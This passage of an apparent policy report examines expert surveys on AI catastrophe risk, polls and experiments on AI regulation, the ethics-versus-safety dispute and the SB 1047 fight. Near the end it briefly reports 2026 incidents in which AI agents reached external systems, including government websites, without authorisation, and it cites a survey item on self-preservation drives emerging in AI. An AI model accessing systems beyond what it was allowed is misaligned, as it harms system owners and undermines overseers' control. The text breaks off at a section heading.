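News reports tended to oversimplify the survey's results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines saying that researchers think there is a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. That wording omits disempowerment, which some respondents may have considered much more likely than extinction. It also makes a median sound like a shared view. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called the 5 percent median a mean.

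The wording of the questions also affected the results. When asked how good or bad advanced AI would be overall, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction given as the example. When asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, between 41 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance, depending on the version of the question. Even among the 68 percent who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

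A low response rate biases a survey when people's views affect whether they reply, but not by itself. Suppose 400 of 1,000 researchers are worried about catastrophe. If 15 percent of the worried ones reply and 10 percent of the others do, the survey gets 60 answers from each group, so half of respondents are worried, compared with 40 percent of all the researchers. The bias could equally run the other way. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. The audience at a public Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent to a similar question, which shows how much self-selection might matter, though the wording and answer format differed and more than two years had passed.

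In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked about reasons instead of probabilities. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied, about 10 percent. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
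| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| People can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

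At least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people overstate them, since 77% and 43% add up to 120%. A question that offers only "worried" or "not worried" would misclassify these people.

Field found that respondents fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The first group knew less about AI safety research. Only 21 percent of all respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

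Field's data support this only modestly. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so each accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. Most of the safety researchers came from the same fellowship programme that paid for the study, and they knew the terms because of their work. Field also had respondents read a short passage, usually a warning about AI or technology, and found no clear change in their views. LeCun has argued with Bengio about safety for years and is certainly well informed about it.

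### The comparison with tobacco and climate

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described how a small group of physicists helped industries and free-market think tanks dispute the evidence on smoking and global warming. The physicists only had to make the science seem unresolved, because governments would wait to act as long as it did. Field hints at a parallel when he compares scepticism about AI safety, which he writes could be catastrophic, to the scepticism about climate science that delayed policy.

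There is no scientific consensus on AI catastrophe like the ones the merchants of doubt attacked. Estimates of its probability run from effectively zero, according to LeCun, to 99 percent, according to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating one. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that an insurer can use records of past car accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds, but AI catastrophe has neither a record nor a reliable model. The surveys therefore measure researchers' beliefs, not the size of the risk. A scientist who says the risk is tiny is taking one side of an open question, but anyone who claims that serious researchers don't worry about it misrepresents both surveys.

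The funding also looks different from the tobacco case, where companies secretly paid for research to protect their products. LeCun's interests are large but public. He worked for Meta when it opposed SB 1047, and AMI Labs has since raised over $1 billion to develop an alternative to language models. He gains if investors agree that such models are a dead end, and he would lose from limits on open research. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Li's company, World Labs, and Ng runs a venture fund. Narayanan and Kapoor work at a university, although Kapoor is also a fellow at Mozilla, which campaigned against SB 1047. These ties are a reason to check the scientists' arguments carefully, but they don't show that the scientists are insincere.

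Unlike cigarette makers, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have come close to warning that their products might kill everyone. Some dissenters think these warnings serve a commercial purpose. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the attack on Hugging Face "primarily a public-relations story promoted by OpenAI" in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, because calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful. This may explain some of OpenAI's language, but not the attack itself, which Hugging Face disclosed five days before OpenAI did.

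Honest dissenters should also be willing to make claims that could turn out wrong. LeCun predicted in May 2026 that the AI industry would recognise the shift away from language models by early 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor have published predictions and tests for years, which they list in *At a glance*, and their September essay makes the kind of admissions that merchants of doubt avoided. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique of their work, says that events have already refuted some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will.

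Industries can still use scientists' sincere doubts the way tobacco companies used doubts they had paid for. A lobbyist who quotes LeCun to a senator only needs to make the risk of AI catastrophe look unsettled, and it is unsettled. The tobacco case offers little guidance on what the senator should do, because the evidence that smoking kills was already strong when the industry was promoting doubt about it.

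## Survey experiments and polls on AI regulation

Opponents of AI limits can try to persuade the public as well as officials. If most voters came to believe that safety rules would give China the lead in AI, legislators would have much less reason to pass them. Survey experiments can test whether such an argument persuades people, and polls can show whether public opinion has changed.

### How a survey experiment isolates a frame

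Suppose researchers divide 2,000 people at random into two equal groups. One group reads a paragraph arguing that safety rules would help China, the other reads nothing, and both answer the same question about a proposed rule. If 60 percent of those who read nothing support the rule, but 54 percent of those who read the paragraph do, the paragraph probably caused the difference. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, party and everything else. With groups this large, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points.

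Results are much harder to interpret without a comparison group. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked Americans how fast the country should develop AI, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and asked again. The share who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33 percent. Some of that rise may reflect a real change of opinion, but people who hear a warning and then get the same question can guess which answer the pollster expects.

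An effect on survey respondents may not carry over to legislators, who can hear from both sides for months and have to consider donors, party leaders and colleagues. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the political scientist Adam Zelizer described briefing about 75 legislators in a Southern state on real bills. The centre reports that lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues. An argument could therefore fail with the public and still win votes by persuading one specialist on a committee. Diplomats negotiate under instructions, so an argument would have to persuade their governments as well.

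### Existential-risk headlines and present harms

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 people on Prolific, an online survey platform. They balanced their samples for ideology and gender. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ only in topic.

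The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed average ratings, compared with the control group.

| What participants rated | Study 1 (February 2024, 3,000 Americans) | Study 2 (May 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons) | Study 3 (June 2024, 4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | — | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | — | +0.12* |
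| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | — | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | — | −0.42* | +0.11* |

\* Not statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests.

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of the 69 tests would be expected to pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance.

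The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment and did not recur in the larger Study 3. In Study 1, the headlines made people more worried about immediate harms. These results count against a large distraction effect on individual readers, but they can't rule out a small one. The effect on existential concern was also modest, and in Study 3 it was no longer significant when people answered on a ten-point scale.

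Participants consistently thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for advocacy groups, similarly concluded from message tests that the public engages more with harms such as job loss than with extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of a single set of headlines in 2024, and their samples were not nationally representative. They also measured individuals' concern, and as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas and funding. A foundation could move money from bias audits to catastrophic risk without anyone becoming less worried about bias.

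Hoes and Gilardi's article deals only with distraction, but other researchers could use their published data to check whether optimistic news about AI lowers support for AI governance. One group read only about AI's benefits, and Study 2 also asked about support for governance.

### The race with China

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) describes an experiment on the China argument. All respondents first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the US and China was beginning. Some then read an article in which a security official said the US should invest heavily to stay ahead. Others read a warning from Elon Musk that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, or a similar warning from Stephen Hawking that appealed to common humanity.

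The article about staying ahead did little to change opinions. Musk's warning lowered support for more US investment in military AI by 27 percent, but Hawking's had little effect, so the result may depend on the wording or the speaker. The experiment probably understates the China argument's effect, because the control group had also read about an arms race. The questions were about military investment and cooperation with China, not safety rules for companies.

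In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested a similar frame on legislators by working with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails presented AI policy as a matter of technological competition and others as a matter of ethics. The two frames attracted equal engagement, measured by link clicks and by webinar registrations and attendance. This was true regardless of party, according to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). Including a story raised engagement by 34 percent over the control emails, and including expert information raised it by 28 percent. But a click shows only interest, and an opponent of AI rules might click to find out what supporters are planning.

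In several polls, voters had to choose between caution on AI and competitiveness. In December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters wanted careful development to manage risks, while 2 in 10 wanted rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of 2,702 voters preferred stricter rules even if the US might lose its lead. In March 2025, his firm, Change Research, had found a similar majority for stricter rules even if American companies would become less competitive.

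RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Many people apparently accept the opponents' premise about China but reject their conclusion that safety rules should give way. These polls can't show how much the argument changed anyone's views, because every respondent heard the same trade-off.

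### Innovation, party cues and untested frames

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries compared proposals that aimed at either innovation or safety, gave authority to governments or companies, and worked nationally or internationally. People chose a proposal about 56 percent of the time when it aimed at safety and 44 percent when it aimed at innovation, a gap of 12 percentage points and about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. Americans were among those who favoured safety most strongly, while the result in China was not statistically significant.

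This experiment measures people's preferences before they hear counterarguments. A warning that a particular rule would delay a cancer drug might have a larger effect than the word "innovation".

In a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed voters quotations from opponents of AI regulation without naming the speakers. Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation drew 32 percent agreement and 31 percent disagreement. For David Sacks's call to remove red tape, 35 percent agreed and 21 percent disagreed. By comparison, 44 percent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's statement that AI works against "the working man". These figures measure agreement with each statement, not whether reading it changed anyone's view of regulation.

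In an experiment within the same survey, each respondent considered a Democratic or Republican candidate with one randomly chosen position on AI, and said whether that position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. In the 17 states where Donald Trump did best in 2024, supporting limits on state AI laws hurt Republican candidates among both parties' voters. In other states it did not hurt them. People often predict their own votes badly. The institute that published the survey had also campaigned against such limits, although random assignment makes the comparison harder to bias.

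That experiment shows how a policy affects voters' opinion of a candidate. To test party cues, researchers would instead tell voters where a party stands and then ask them about the policy. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) comes fairly close, although its respondents read about deceptive uses of AI by one party's candidates, not about the party's position on regulation. They later answered a question about whether the development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately. In a group of 1,477 who much preferred the Republican Party, 41 percent said yes.

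Party cues do change people's views on other subjects. Hertz (2021), in *How Sensitive are Partisans to Out-Party Cues?*, repeated an earlier experiment and found that partisans changed their policy preferences in response to leaders of both parties. *How new issues become polarized* attributes early bipartisan support for AI policy among state legislators partly to the absence of established party cues. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes research suggesting that this has begun to change.

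No published experiments seem to have tested two of the opponents' main arguments, that safety rules would help large companies capture their regulators and that experts disagree about catastrophic risk. Nor does anyone seem to have tested how the China argument, or opposition from a party's leaders, affects support for a specific safety bill. The argument about expert disagreement would be easy to test by telling half of a sample that Yann LeCun rejects Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and then asking everyone whether they support mandatory testing.

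Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) provides some indirect evidence on expert disagreement. It describes focus groups that reacted to scripts for and against safety rules. In July, participants supported six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is generally true, doubts about catastrophe may do little to reduce public support for the rules. However, the groups were small, and the firm was looking for the best way to argue for safeguards.

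How AI is framed can change some people's views of regulation. In a 2024 experiment by Heinrich and Witko, cited in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), stressing that AI could replace jobs raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology.

### Polls of 2025 and 2026

Support for regulation depends on what the pollster asks, and the polls below come from organisations with different interests. Pew Research Center, which published *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), and the university behind the poll in Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* have no obvious stake in the result. A Democratic and a Republican firm jointly ran the poll in Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). Verasight's *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated*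 (2026) is a polling company's press release, and Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation.

| Date | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned | Pew Research Center |
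| 2025 | Should the government strictly regulate AI? | 58% agreed | Cobb County Courier |
| April 2026 | How much should the government regulate AI? | 91% at least some, including 57% significantly | Verasight |
| May 2026 | Should regulation put protecting the public or promoting innovation first? | 80% the public, 19% innovation | Fox News |
| 2026 | Should the government formally review the most advanced models before wide release? | 68% in favour | Star-Telegram |
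| November 2026 | Will AI harm society more than it helps? (NBC exit poll) | Two thirds said more harm | NDTV Profit |

The questions are paraphrased. Most are easy to agree with. Protecting the public sounds good to almost everyone, but a voter who wants "significant" regulation may still dislike a particular bill. The question about reviewing advanced models before release is the closest to a real proposal for frontier AI.

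Only repeated questions can establish a trend. In the Fox News poll, 63 percent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up seven points in two years. Change Research also found majorities for stricter rules in two surveys a year apart. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults, two thirds thought the government had done too little about AI, with almost no difference between the parties, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*.

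Any success opponents have had therefore probably did not come mainly from changing public opinion. They may still have influenced it, since regulation might be even more popular if nobody had argued against it.

### Influence without a change in public opinion

Some counter-framing targets officials. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement just after Donald Trump's second inauguration, using it to tell "Dear President Trump" that America "Must Win the AI War". An official who already doubts a rule can use such an argument to justify opposing it, even if most voters disagree. Officials may also be easier to persuade. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation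 less strongly than others, and many officials have similar backgrounds.

Counter-framing could also make AI regulation a lower priority for voters who support it. TheBlaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reports early CNN exit polls in which 39 percent of voters named the economy as their top concern, 32 percent democracy and 14 percent immigration. The six reported answers add up to 100 percent, so voters apparently couldn't choose AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important one. Much of the opposition to data centres concerns local resources and the environment, so a legislator could satisfy those voters without regulating frontier AI. There is no evidence that opponents' arguments caused this ranking, and the economy would probably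 have come first anyway.

Supporters of AI regulation can still disagree about who should regulate. In the December Fox News poll, 28 percent of voters chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the US government to regulate AI effectively. Opponents can exploit distrust of government without defending AI. Engagious found that conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation", which gives opponents a reason to keep the discussion general.

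International rules divide voters more than domestic ones do. In May 2026, 51 percent wanted the US to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, including six in ten Democrats, and 49 percent wanted it to act alone, including six in ten Republicans. Talk of a race with China could widen that division without reducing support for rules at home. It could also backfire on opponents of regulation, since some conservative men in Engagious's groups worried that American rules would leave China unconstrained, and most of them wanted a binding international agreement.

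## Whether AI ethics critics helped deregulation

Some of the harshest critics of warnings about AI catastrophe want stricter rules for AI companies. They study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the mistreatment of data workers, and usually call their field AI ethics. AI safety advocates, who worry more about what future systems could do, have accused them of unintentionally helping companies that want no rules. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe the two communities as overlapping, but relations between them can be bad. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, as saying that the two groups "despise each other".

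### What the critics argue

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots". Three days later Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on that paper replied on the website of DAIR (2023), a research institute Gebru had founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They listed harms that the letter left out, including the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power. They also objected to describing programs as minds, because this leads people to trust chatbots too much and to forget that the builders are responsible.

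Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face (not the sceptic Melanie Mitchell) was another co-author. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she said the letter promoted a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI", the institute behind the letter. Elon Musk's foundation was one of the institute's major donors.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a broader attack in a 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) introduces. The acronym stands for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence through these movements to Anglo-American eugenics, and argue that people in the field use the language of safety "to evade accountability". An idea's ancestry does little to help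 decide whether a model could help someone make a virus. Their engineering argument is better. It holds, in Jaiswal's summary, that nobody can build a system for safety without defining its uses. If so, that is a reason for tighter limits on general-purpose models.

Emily Bender, another co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case to general readers in their 2025 book, *The AI Con*. They treat predictions of doom and utopia as two forms of the same hype. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) adds that presenting superintelligence as humanity's destiny puts it above "democratic governance, planetary boundaries, and corporate accountability".

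The evidence for the distraction argument is mixed. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found little sign that headlines about extinction make readers less worried about present harms. Money and official attention could still shift away from those harms. AlgorithmWatch points out that Open Philanthropy, a large donor, has given $336 million to safety research focused on alignment, but this figure doesn't show that any of the money would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination.

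These critics want companies to face more obligations. "Stochastic Parrots" asks for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model architectures and would hold companies accountable for what their products produce. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* complains of a "swift and aggressive narrative attack" on AI regulation. In Bloomfield's terms, the critics are competitor entrepreneurs, and a lobbyist winning a vote by quoting them wouldn't make them antipreneurs.

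### The accusation and how to test it

Arnold and Toner (2024), of a Georgetown University research centre, make the accusation most carefully in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, and they blame both camps. Many ethics researchers dismiss the risk of extinction as hype, while many safety advocates treat existing harms as trivial beside the catastrophes they fear. By attacking each other, Arnold and Toner write, the two groups "are helping clear the field for tech lobbyists". Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, by a member of the safety community, similarly suggests that companies benefit from the quarrel and may encourage it.

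The accusation combines four claims that researchers can check separately:

- Opponents of AI rules cited the ethics critics or repeated their arguments.
- They did so while a decision was still open.
- The people making the decision accepted the point.
- The decision would otherwise have been different.

For the first claim, a citation is much better evidence of borrowing than a similar phrase, because a person can call catastrophic risk "speculative" without having read Gebru or Bender. It is an obvious word for an event that hasn't happened.

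### Citations and echoes in the fight over SB 1047

The best evidence for the accusation comes from California in August 2024, when the legislature was considering SB 1047, Scott Wiener's bill on catastrophic harm. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, told Wiener that his bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". She thought it largely ignored "demonstrable" risks such as discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage. Two days later, CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby, reprinted her complaint.

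In a letter to Governor Newsom on 15 August, Lofgren and seven other House Democrats criticised the bill for focusing on the most extreme risks imaginable, according to GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Four days later Lofgren and Representative Anna Eshoo wrote to the speaker of the State Assembly and copied Newsom. A free-market coalition also asked Newsom to veto the bill, in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*.

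| Letter or article | Complaint about the risks in SB 1047 | Source given for the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Lofgren to Wiener, 7 August | "Hypothetical" risks come before "demonstrable" ones | A study of open models by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues |
| CalChamber, 9 August | The same | Lofgren |
| Lofgren and Eshoo to the speaker, 19 August | "Speculative misuse" comes before scams and non-consensual pornography | A news report about an FBI warning |
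| R Street coalition to Newsom, before the veto | The harms are "entirely theoretical" | A study concluding that language models can't learn new skills independently |

None of these complaints relies on the ethics critics, although Lofgren's wording is close to theirs. The letter of 19 August does cite the critics elsewhere. In a footnote about the committee's hearings, House Science Committee Democrats say that Bender's testimony in October 2023 "directly contradicted many of the assumptions underpinning SB 1047". As evidence that safety researchers disagree about basic definitions, they cite a paper by Deborah Raji, who has also accused the safety community of distracting from present harms. They also cite Mozilla's statement on openness, which Amba Kak of AI Now signed.

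So opponents of an AI safety bill did cite ethics critics while the decision was open, which confirms the first two claims, at least for this bill. However, Bender testified several months before Wiener introduced the bill, so she can't have been asking anyone to reject it. Lofgren and Eshoo were also poor examples of deregulators. They praised the bill's whistleblower protections and reporting requirements, and asked for "a more thoughtful, targeted approach to address real-world harm". They opposed this particular bill, and they objected to California writing rules on a subject they thought belonged to Congress.

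Their complaint about neglected harms was also weak on its merits. California legislators had introduced more than 50 AI bills that session, and about 30 were still pending in August. One would have required impact assessments for automated decision tools, and several dealt with deepfakes. Legislators could support both those bills and SB 1047. Wiener complained that several of the technology companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the other bills.

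### How much the critiques mattered

The letter to the Assembly speaker failed, since the Assembly passed SB 1047. Newsom then vetoed the bill, objecting that it ignored where people used a model. This objection resembles the ethics critics' interest in how companies and governments use AI, but it also resembles Andrew Ng's argument that governments should regulate applications, and Newsom could have reached it independently. He rejected the critics' most distinctive argument, saying California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The evidence that he took his objection from the critics is therefore weak.

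The last claim, that the decision would otherwise have gone differently, has even less support. Without Bender's testimony, Lofgren and Eshoo would still have argued that tests for dangerous models were immature, that the bill would discourage open models and strengthen large companies, and that the federal government should control the physical materials for weapons. The R Street coalition and Andreessen Horowitz could argue that the bill would harm innovation without help from the ethics critics. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Lofgren said that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data" and repeated that the issue belonged at the federal level (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

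Companies have used similar language outside California. Transformer quotes Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, saying that governments should focus on "current problems" and not "speculative future risks". His example of a current problem was detecting AI-generated content, which is much less awkward for Meta than worker exploitation or the concentration of power. Arnold and Toner quote another technology executive who wanted no regulation until "some meaningful harm" was happening, as opposed to "imaginary scenarios". He agreed with the critics that the scenarios were imaginary but ignored their main point, that serious harm was already happening.

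The press spread the critique to audiences the critics probably didn't have in mind. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* put "fearmongering" in its headline, but it also quoted the sentence in which the "Stochastic Parrots" researchers endorsed some of the letter's recommendations. A reader could have concluded that experts saw no reason for rules, but there is no evidence that the coverage changed a policy.

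### Deregulators who reject both camps

The most determined opponents of AI rules are usually hostile to ethics researchers as well. Arnold and Toner point out that Andreessen's manifesto lists "tech ethics" and "social responsibility" alongside "existential risk" under the heading "The Enemy". Michael Kratsios of the White House called existential risk an "ideological fixation", much as Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors had called longtermism a dangerous ideology. But Kratsios dismissed climate and equity, which these critics care a great deal about, in similar terms.

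Their actions fit this pattern. Officials persuaded to put present harms first would have had reason not to sue over Colorado's AI Act, which covered systems such as hiring software.

Their other arguments also have known sources. Andreessen's claim that safety rules serve large companies resembles the critics' suspicion of corporate motives, but he took it from Bruce Yandle's theory of Baptists and bootleggers. Abiri attributes deregulation mainly to the fear that a rival power will dominate AI, a fear that would have existed without any quarrel among researchers. Donald Trump's return to office in 2025 is another obvious explanation for the change in American policy.

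### Did the quarrel split the coalition for rules?

Companies could also gain from the quarrel if ethics and safety groups refused to support each other's bills, but the public record has several examples of the two groups supporting the same measures. According to Transformer, both supported the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI. *More evidence X-risk amplifies action against current AI*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, argues that they backed many of the same policies in the EU act for different reasons. For example, a requirement that developers show their products are safe can catch a biased hiring tool as well as a dangerous model.

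Federal preemption gives both groups a reason to cooperate, since it could cancel the laws each values. Alan Butler of EPIC and Doug Fiefia defended state laws at the December 2026 panel, but EPIC's main concern is privacy, so this is only indirect evidence about the ethics critics. The Senate rejected the moratorium in 2025, so any split between the groups wasn't deep enough to save the moratorium.

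Arnold and Toner list policies that could appeal to both sides: more technical expertise in government, better ways to measure AI systems, independent audits, public tracking of incidents, disclosure by developers, and clear liability for harm. Another essay on the same forum, *We are fighting a shared battle*, calls for a broader coalition because reducing both kinds of harm requires much the same actions. But shared interests don't guarantee cooperation, because campaigners have limited time and legislators may pass one AI bill and feel they have dealt with the subject.

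To show that the split kept a law from being enacted, a researcher would need to find a bill that failed narrowly after ethics groups withheld their support. SB 1047 doesn't qualify, because the legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it. Ethics groups might have influenced him if they had campaigned for it, but that is speculation.

### Safety language as an argument against oversight

Yew and Judge (2025) make a similar accusation about AI safety work. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, they argue that companies can use it to avoid binding rules. Both list an affiliation with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which researches AI safety, so the criticism comes from within the field.

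Yew and Judge start from a distinction made by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who studied how peer-to-peer networks got round copyright law. Wu distinguished avoidance, in which a company designs its technology to escape an existing law, from change, in which it tries to get a more favourable law. An example of avoidance is training a model on synthetic data, which may allow a company to argue that privacy law doesn't apply because the data describes no real person. Wu thought of change mainly as lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that technical practices can serve the same purpose, because they make voluntary standards look like an adequate substitute for law.

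Yew and Judge's strongest example is evaluations, the tests companies run for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have promised to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level in these tests, and present the tests as rigorous. But OpenAI told the US government that the science of evaluating AI risks was "nascent", and Anthropic, writing about SB 1047, called this immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge describe a loop in which the tests are good enough to justify trusting companies, but too immature to write into law. Research funded partly by the companies then improves the tests and adds to their authority.

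The two positions can be consistent. A company may have good reason to delay a release because of a test that wrongly raises an alarm one time in five, even though that test would be a poor basis for a fine. But a company that argues this should also admit that its voluntary framework is unreliable and that outsiders need some way to check it. Yew and Judge complain that Britain's safety institute often kept its results private. The institute has since published some results, including those from its 2026 tests of how well open models can hack.

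Yew and Judge's other examples are weaker. Google asked the EU in 2021 to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, and the final act exempts it in part, though not for high-risk systems. But Google's argument was about innovation, so this isn't a case of safety language. Yew and Judge also report that a European Parliament document described Constitutional AI, a method in which one model supervises another according to written principles, as ensuring that the AI follows its rules. Officials who believe this might see less need for human oversight, but Yew and Judge don't identify a rule that anyone dropped as a result.

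The same four claims are a fair test of the reverse accusation, which is stronger on the third. Companies argued that the science was immature while legislators were considering SB 1047. Lofgren made the same argument before she mentioned existential risk, writing on 7 August that "the science surrounding AI safety is still in its infancy". She may have reached that view through her committee's own work on technical standards. More importantly, legislators agreed to Anthropic's request to limit penalties imposed before any harm occurred. No ethics critic obtained anything comparable. But a company with no interest in safety research would probably have asked for the same change, so it is hard to say how much the safety language contributed.

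Yew and Judge don't claim that the techniques protect no one. They also quote Anthropic as seeing benefits in "pushing AI companies to invest in developing this science", which is an argument for some kind of law.

Safety advocates can reply that many of them reject voluntary standards as a substitute for regulation. After the veto, Senator Wiener complained that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". A year later his office presented SB 53 as a way to write the companies' existing promises into law. The voluntary frameworks thus gave legislators a model to copy, which is the opposite of what Yew and Judge fear. But SB 53 was much milder than SB 1047, so the frameworks may also have made the weaker law look sufficient. Arnold and Toner call current measurement techniques rudimentary and still want audits, disclosure and liability, which shows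 that immature science needn't be a reason to wait.

### Records that could settle the dispute

Lofgren and Eshoo attached a memo by committee staff to their letter of 19 August. Earlier drafts of that memo, or interviews with the staff who wrote it, could show whether Bender's testimony shaped their opinion or they added the footnote afterwards. The most useful records on the veto would be the bill analyses by Newsom's advisers and notes of his meetings. If these showed that the advisers recommended a veto because the bill neglected discrimination, and cited the ethics critics on that point, the accusation would be much stronger.

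Researchers can already do some of this work with public comments. The citations that Tran and colleagues extracted should be fairly complete, since their method found about 90 percent of the citing sentences in a test. Researchers could search those citations for works by Gebru, Bender and AI Now, and check whether businesses cite them to oppose safety rules or civil society groups cite them to ask for more. The search would miss arguments borrowed without citation. Comparing a company's comments from before and after March 2023 could help, because a company that was already calling catastrophic risk speculative in 2022 did not get that argument from the reply to the pause letter.

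## Opponents' positions before and after the 2026 agent incidents

AI agents from several companies reached external computer systems without authorisation in 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed such incidents, and that OpenAI's involved US and Australian government websites. Most of the news came out between July and October, so researchers can compare what opponents of AI limits said before and after.

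### Why a shock might weaken defenders

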